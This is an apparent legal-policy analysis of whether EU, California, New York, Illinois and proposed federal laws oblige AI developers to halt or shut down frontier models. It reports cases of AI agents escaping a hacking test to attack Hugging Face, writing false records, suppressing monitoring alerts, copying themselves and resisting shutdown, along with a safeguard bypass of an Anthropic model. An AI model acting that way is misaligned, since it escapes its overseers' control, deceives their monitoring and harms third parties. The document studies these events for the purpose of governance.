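In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told it that they didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to them. The next month DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, although existing users could keep using it. Downloads resumed in April, after the regulator had found that DeepSeek was sending users' data abroad without their consent.

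None of these cases began with someone contesting a decision. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data whether or not it leads to a decision about anyone. The Korean regulator likewise acted on how DeepSeek handled personal data. These powers resemble an operator's duty to control a system more than a person's right to contest a decision, because they apply to the whole service and an authority can use them before any individual shows harm.

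They are a poor substitute for such a duty, though, because they depend on a fault in the use of personal data. A developer could have a sound legal basis for all its training data and still lose control of an agent that attacks another company. The measures also affected only the services the companies ran themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an order against the company did not affect copies already running on other people's computers.

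### What redrafting could fix

Legislators could close some of these gaps without abandoning the right to contest decisions. The easiest change would be to replace the word "solely". *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is already unclear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. A statute can avoid this problem by covering decisions in which AI played a substantial part, as Colorado's original act would have done. It would then not matter whether the recruiter who used the chatbot had thought about the rating.

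A statute could also require the deployer to carry out the review and the model's developer to supply the information needed for it. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment could cover more deployers too. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it applies to credit scoring but not to most private employers, although hiring raises similar concerns about fairness. With these changes, a right to contest would work about as well for a decision made with a general-purpose model as for one made with a bank's scoring program.

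An AI system can harm someone without making a decision about them. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine a personal assistant agent that books a medical appointment and has access to the user's finances. If it sent those financial details to the clinic, the user would be harmed but would have no decision to contest. A statute could define "decision" to include everything an agent does, which would let the user demand a review. But the reviewer would have nothing to reverse, and could offer only an apology or money. Liability law can already provide compensation without treating the harm as a decision.

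For irreversible harm, the law could let people object before an agent acts. This might work for an account closure, which a business can announce a week ahead. But the operator would have to make the agent wait, and identify and warn everyone the action might affect, so most of the protection would come from the operator's duty. A right to object in advance would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack and couldn't have warned anyone.

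An individual right to human review works least well against harms that affect everyone. A borrower can opt out of automated lending and have a loan officer decide instead, but nobody can opt out of an attack on the power grid. The ICO's report on agents expressly excludes "collective disempowerment" from its scope. Even group rights require a decision that affects the whole group and that it can challenge. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control, everyone would share an interest in stopping it, but a right to review would not give anyone the power to do so.

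## Do US frontier AI laws oblige developers to intervene in or halt a model?

Individuals have no right to stop a frontier model, so stopping one depends on its developer's duties. Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. All three laws treat loss of control as a danger, but none expressly requires a developer to stop a model. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

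A developer might still have to stop one because its own published framework says so, or because a court orders it to.

### Where the laws mention loss of control

This section starts with SB 53 because the other two laws share much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, shows that most of the act's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

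The act doesn't define "loss of control", but its definition of *catastrophic risk* includes the idea. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that escapes control but couldn't plausibly do that much harm doesn't meet this definition, so the developer's framework doesn't have to cover it.

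Loss of control also appears in the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report to the state. The definition covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The other incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury.

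The act also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, which leaves some doubt about whether its rules cover a model before release.

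Gluck writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way.

### Publishing, reporting and following a framework

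The laws impose three kinds of duty on large developers. A duty to halt would be a fourth.

| Duty | What a large developer must do | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Put its frontier framework online, and issue a report with each new model | No |
| Report | Tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | No |
| Follow its own framework | Do what the framework says | Only if the framework says to stop |
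| Halt | Nothing expressly | No such duty exists |

Along with the publishing duty, California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company falsely announced that it could shut down any of its models within minutes, the state could fine it for the statement, unless the company had made it reasonably and in good faith. A company that had never claimed this ability would not break the law by lacking it.

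An incident report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But these duties cover only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. Read literally, SB 53 wouldn't require a report if a model copied itself to an outside server without deceiving anyone, until somebody was hurt.

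The duty to follow a framework is the most promising of the three. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so California can enforce promises that companies used to make voluntarily. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers, one with revenue of $500 million.

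The penalty clause mentions only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What a framework can commit a company to

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company applies, and its response to critical safety incidents. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The company doesn't have to promise to stop anything, and could commit only to a meeting of senior staff after each incident.

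Suppose two companies' models learn to switch off the software that monitors them. One company has promised in its framework to suspend such a model immediately, while the other has promised only that senior staff will consider an appropriate response. If both companies keep their models running, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, provided that its senior staff met. The duty to follow their own frameworks therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

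Some companies have nevertheless written a halt into their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of any model that reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level. This version also sets Critical levels only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It treats a model's ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it, so evading monitoring alone wouldn't trigger the halt.

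Developers can change such commitments, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The version it adopted in February 2026 dropped that general promise and made any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors.

SB 53 lets a company make material changes to its framework without anyone's approval, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many frontier developers are quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The 30-day rule should at least make this harder to do quietly.

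A dispute over OpenAI's commitments could test how binding a framework is. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released new models without doing so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that promise was part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it would violate SB 53. California would have to enforce a promise to halt a model in the same way, by suing for a penalty after the company had failed to stop.

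### What legislators removed

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required each large developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled. The requirement, an amendment that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted in July 2025, did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those that other people had downloaded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stresses in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that this was "a disclosure requirement only". SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have the shutdown capability itself.

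The enacted law doesn't include the amendment. The duty would have been modest, but to answer the question publicly, a company would first have had to find out whether its shutdown procedure worked. The ban on misleading statements would have discouraged it from exaggerating.

The July text would also have made developers state what they would do when a model reached each danger threshold. A company could have said it would take no action, but few would have wanted to publish that, and some might have promised to stop. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they approach "applying mitigations". It also omits the annual independent audits that would have started in 2030. The July text would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but they now send the state confidential summaries instead.

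The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a framework. California later strengthened the law by adding the words "comply with", which made explicit the developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, but it dropped the provision asking companies whether they could shut down a model.

New York made a larger concession. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed the ban. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

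A company could not have been sure in advance that it was complying with the ban, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model's risk is unreasonable. The ban also covered only deployment, so it might have done little about a model still in testing. But it would have let a court find that a model was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own framework perfectly, which none of the three laws now clearly allows.

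### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit the three kinds of incident that require harm, even though it looks like the kind of event incident reporting is for. Arnold and Llerena therefore concentrate on whether it fits the kind that involves deception. They wrote within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and METR's report, published in late August, adds evidence on some of these points.

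| What the definition requires | Evidence that the break-in met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents got around their isolation and used an unauthorized message board; at least 96 transcripts contain false records | The false records METR found were small tests, and the agents may simply have used every means of doing the task |
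| Not part of an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI | The agents were in an evaluation, and OpenAI had told them to hack |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents attacked a real company without human direction | Little damage and no injuries |

The act's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception that a test was designed to elicit. This is narrower than Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, implies when it describes the reporting rules as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". OpenAI's test invited the agents to attack a practice target, and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to see whether they would escape and hide their activity. Arnold and Llerena also think the break-in arguably falls outside the exclusion.

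They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to show, because the break-in fell far short of an event that kills dozens of people. That may be slightly too generous to OpenAI. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents is some evidence that a much more damaging one is possible. But the act requires an *increase* in risk without specifying a baseline, so OpenAI could argue that people already knew its models were good at hacking.

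Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. METR had not yet published its findings about false records. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This reading may also matter in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

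Under the July 2025 draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. That version also covered loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, and Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines. Gluck still includes property loss in California's definition, but the enacted text doesn't, and neither does a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

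Even a mandatory report would have come too late to stop the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a report would have been due by 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before either deadline, but the attack had already been over for more than a week. A report on the warning signs in late May could have helped more, but nobody had been hurt then either, so the act would have required one only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

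Another disclosure by OpenAI may fit the definition better. According to Boone's (2026) account of California's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the statute's wording about subverting a developer's monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

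Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control reportable even if it harms nobody. They would also give agencies power to adjust the rules and demand details, such as how long a company took to detect an incident and regain control. These details would be the best evidence of whether a developer can stop its models, and current laws don't require them.

SB 53 provides for updates to only some of its parts, although Newsom's office replied to critics that it "was designed to be updated". The act's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and leads only to recommendations. It doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which legislators would have to revisit on their own initiative. They now have support from OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026,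 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Court orders, filings and audits

A court can sometimes order a company to do something no statute expressly requires, but SB 53 provides little basis for such an order, because its only remedy for a breach of the developer's safety duties is a fine. The act does allow injunctions to protect whistleblowers, so a California judge could order a company to stop retaliating against an employee who had warned the attorney general about a dangerous model. It gives the judge no express power to order the company to shut down the model.

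New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is more useful because the attorney general can ask for an injunction as well as a fine. If a developer promised in its framework to suspend any model that disabled its monitoring, and then failed to suspend one, a judge could order it to do so. Without such a promise, the attorney general would have to find another violation, such as failing to report an incident on time, and a judge might hesitate to switch off a model for that. Courts can issue emergency orders quickly, but only after someone asks, and developers have up to 72 hours to report an incident.

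New York also has a rule that looks more like a power to halt a model. According to Gluck, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Department of Financial Services. It must also pay its share of the programme's costs. On its face, the rule covers even a model still in development.

But the statement gives only the company's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every two years. The requirement is best understood as a way of making sure that the state knows whom to contact. The ban on operating without a statement would apply to a developer that forgot to renew, even if its model was safe, and would not stop a developer with a current statement from running a model it had lost control of. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid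 costs, and the attorney general might be able to enforce the ban with an injunction.

Illinois requires independent audits, which could make a company's commitment to halt dangerous models more credible. An auditor could discover, ideally before anything went wrong, that a company had promised to suspend such models and had no procedure for doing so. But an audit can't interrupt a running model, and auditors mostly compare what a company does with what it has promised, so they would have little to check at a company that had never promised to halt a model.

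Audits would at least show whether companies follow the laws. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using laws much older than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

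The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models securely and under constant monitoring, while removing safeguards and ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 might still become relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, and SB 53 leaves remedies under existing laws intact. If a court accepted that argument, California could seek an injunction, a remedy that SB 53 alone doesn't provide, against a developer that ignored its own framework.

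Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Unlike a right to human review, it lets the state act for everyone at once. It isn't limited to noise and smells, and Californian cities and counties have used it against makers of lead paint. The state argues that nobody should have to pay to protect their computers from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

The state argues that the danger continues, though OpenAI could reply that the attack has ended and there is nothing left to abate. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state obtained the higher figure through an investigation in which it subpoenaed OpenAI.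 On this evidence, the state has learned more about loss of control by using its general investigative powers than from SB 53's incident reports.

The parties also seem to disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, a security alert led it to the agents. This matters because the case is largely about whether OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

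The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, and give up any profits from those practices. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay $2,500 for each of its violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement to each customer.

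The orders matter more than the fines because a judge could forbid OpenAI to run certain tests until it had secured the testing environment, or require staff to stop a test when agents reached the internet. That would be a legal duty to halt, but it would bind only OpenAI, and only after a court had ruled against it or the parties had settled. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people, but a reasonable objection to making safety rules through lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run the same tests.

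## What would a legal duty to shut down a frontier model require?

A complete duty to shut down a frontier model would specify who must stop it, what triggers the duty, how quickly they must act and what counts as stopped. No US law does this, and the two bills that come closest omit some of these details. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, focused on the developer's ability to stop a model. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would also let the government order a shutdown.

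### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control, including copies and modified versions.

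The bill's wording on control excluded copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer that published its model could have complied while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere. The bill would have partly made up for this by requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. But running a downloaded copy takes far less computing power than training the original, so most copies would have escaped this rule too.

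SB 1047 came closer to a duty to halt than SB 53 does. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol describing in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown, and to follow that protocol as written. A developer could still have set conditions for shutdown that were very hard to meet. The bill would also have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

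Newsom's main objection in his veto message was that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The message contains no criticism of the shutdown requirement. His objections are reasonable against a large regulatory scheme but weak against that requirement, because if small models can be dangerous too, their developers should also be able to shut them down.

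Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked other companies' computers. He told two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California could require a kill switch. The agencies also had to consider making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order didn't itself require a shutoff (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

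### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July 2026. The draft that Lieu's office published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offer it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

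Under the revenue test, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer wouldn't be covered for that model until 2028. Those first months are when the developer knows least about how the model behaves in public. A court might avoid this result by treating successive models as one technology. The homeland security secretary could also fix it, because the bill requires the secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

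Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop *inference* (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill would also have the secretary consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

These provisions concern the ability to shut a model down. The bill doesn't require a company to actually do so, however badly the model behaves, unless the secretary orders it.

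### When the secretary could order a shutdown

The secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
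- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes context, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting monitoring, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, whereas SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. It also applies even if people could easily have stopped the system. A model that changed one of its safety settings and was switched off a minute later could meet the definition. The definition is sensible for an early warning but very broad for a power to shut down a major product. The main limit is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

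Before giving an order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must verify this, for example by inspecting the company's premises.

The company has its own right to contest the order. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to reply, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order within 60 days. Leaving the order in force makes sense because a week's delay could defeat the purpose of an emergency stop. But the secretary who gave the order is also the first to review it, and the draft doesn't say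 when an order expires.

Violating the act could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. One that earned $50 billion a year would make about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost of staying online, but the department could ask the attorney general to take it to court.

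The draft also excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. When OpenAI's agent got online in September 2026, the automatic stop failed. If a covered company's off switch failed the same way, the company might not be breaking the law as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days of discovering the failure.

### Whether the bill fits the incidents behind it

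Lieu's office says the bill addresses two events, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the Commerce Department's export restrictions on two Anthropic models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The published draft fits neither event well. It is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the drafters can't have designed it around that case. They apparently didn't adjust it afterwards either, since Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), written in late November, describes the same two limits.

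The bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out, so OpenAI would have a respectable argument that the whole episode was exempt. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that an agent on another company's servers has left that environment. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such condition. An emergency power shouldn't depend on a point that lawyers could dispute for months.

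The secretary's power is also limited to technology that the company offers to third parties. Some of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so the secretary might have had power over the released models involved but not over that one.

| Event in 2026 | Outside structured testing? | Technology offered to third parties? | Otherwise a covered incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
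| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Disputable | Only some of the models | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent gets online (September) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI's internal agents suppress monitoring alerts (disclosed in October) | Yes, if they were doing ordinary work | Unclear | Yes |
| Researchers bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 (June) | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |

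Other incidents raise the same difficulty. In August, Lieu said that unauthorized hacks by AI models made the bill urgent. CNBC's report of the interview, republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), adds that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic found three such cases, in which an outside vendor had mistakenly given its models internet access, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece reposted by Lieu's office.

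The sponsors have a partial answer, because they say the bill also covers future cases in which a deployed model goes rogue. Lieu told CNBC that the bill doesn't slow down how companies build their models and applies once a model is complete. Some exclusion is also justified, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and companies might test less if every successful provocation became a federal incident. But the bill could use a narrower exclusion that exempts whatever a model does inside the test environment but not what it does to computers outside.

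Even without the two limits, an order would have come too late, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The company would then have had 15 days to report. A duty on OpenAI to monitor the test and stop it when agents got online would have been more useful than a power that depends on the government finding out.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government has already taken two frontier models off the market without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use the model to find security weaknesses and show how to exploit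 them.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. *The Captured Exception*, a Substack essay by harmoniousdiscourse, describes the order as a one-page letter that required an export licence before any foreign national, including engineers at Anthropic, could use the models. According to the essay, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand and no published rule to follow.

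According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly argued in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

The episode shows that a company can withdraw a frontier model worldwide quickly. But export controls govern who may access a technology and don't require anyone to switch it off. Anthropic could presumably have kept running both models for its American staff. Such an order would therefore be a poor way to stop a model that was out of control inside its developer's data centre.

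The AI Kill Switch Act might not have given the government a better tool either. Researchers had reported a weakness, which isn't one of the Act's four covered incidents unless the model had already acted on an unintended goal outside a test. Anthropic might also not have met the revenue requirement, since it had only just released the models. The department would probably still have used export law.

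### What a shutdown law has to settle

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The sponsors had said in July that their bill would give the government "clear authority and process". The draft does set out the process in detail, but the objection still has force on the other points.

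Under the federal bill, the homeland security secretary decides whether to order a shutdown. But developers usually learn of a problem first, and in September an agent operated unchecked for two and a half hours even though the people who could stop it worked at the same company. A secretary who has to consult two other officials is unlikely to act faster. It would make more sense to require developers to stop a model themselves when specified events occur, such as the model disabling its monitoring, and to reserve government orders for companies that fail to do so. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act already takes roughly this approach for high-risk systems, requiring deployers to suspend use without waiting for a regulator.

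*When a shutdown is justified* is harder to define. If an order requires deaths, it comes too late, but if any unintended goal is enough, the secretary could act against almost any company. The bill takes the second approach and relies on proportionality to restrain the secretary. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. But the draft uses that phrase only to describe the capabilities companies should have. An order requires an incident that has already occurred, though it need not have hurt anybody.

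The law would also need to define what must stop. SB 1047 expressly included training, while the federal bill mentions inference and access but leaves "shut down" undefined. Stopping inference would prevent an agent from making further decisions, but it wouldn't remove programs the agent had already installed on someone else's computer.

The model may also resist being shut down. Semafor reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. If that happened, a button in the company's software would be useless, but someone could still cut the power to the servers. A law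 could therefore require at least one way to stop the model that doesn't depend on any system the model can reach, and regular tests of it. The federal draft doesn't expressly require either.

A shutdown duty would also have to account for *what depends on the model*. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, every customer lost them, including those the order wasn't about. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that shutdown orders raise concerns about business continuity. If a hospital used a model to schedule operations, an abrupt stop could harm patients. Both drafts require someone to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the federal one mentions backups and earlier versions, but an earlier version may share the flaw that led to the order. Hospitals and similar customers would be better protected if they prepared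 a fallback in advance, which neither draft requires them to do.

A shutdown duty is hardest to apply to models with published weights, because anyone can run a downloaded copy and the developer can't switch it off. Lieu told CNBC that the bill doesn't affect such models as written, and called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they want. The draft might still cover a company that earns enough from selling access to a published model on its own servers, but an order would stop only that service. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* concludes that a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it is a declaration rather than a control. For models with published weights, the last practical moment to intervene is before publication, so a power to block releases is more useful than a power to order shutdowns.

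Finally, a law needs *checks on misuse*. A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. This worry is realistic. According to TechRound, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress on every order. But the report has no deadline, the information companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws, and customers who lose access have no right to petition.

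The sponsors could fairly argue that a statute with deadlines and a named court would improve on the present situation. They complain in their press release that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Anthropic. However, their bill leaves export law unchanged, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to sending letters under that law.

### Other federal proposals

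Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would also owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators, who included Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by 14 September. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections.

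Blocking a release would keep a model's weights from being published, but it wouldn't stop a model that was already in use or one that escaped during testing. The draft would also override state AI laws, so California could lose SB 53 in exchange for a power whose scope the senators hadn't agreed on.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, focuses on transparency, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft of the bill's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws offering more protection. Broadband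 Breakfast reported that the revised text had not appeared by the end of the month.

Moran has separately proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. That deadline is shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act, but Moran's bill would not give the government any power to shut down a model.

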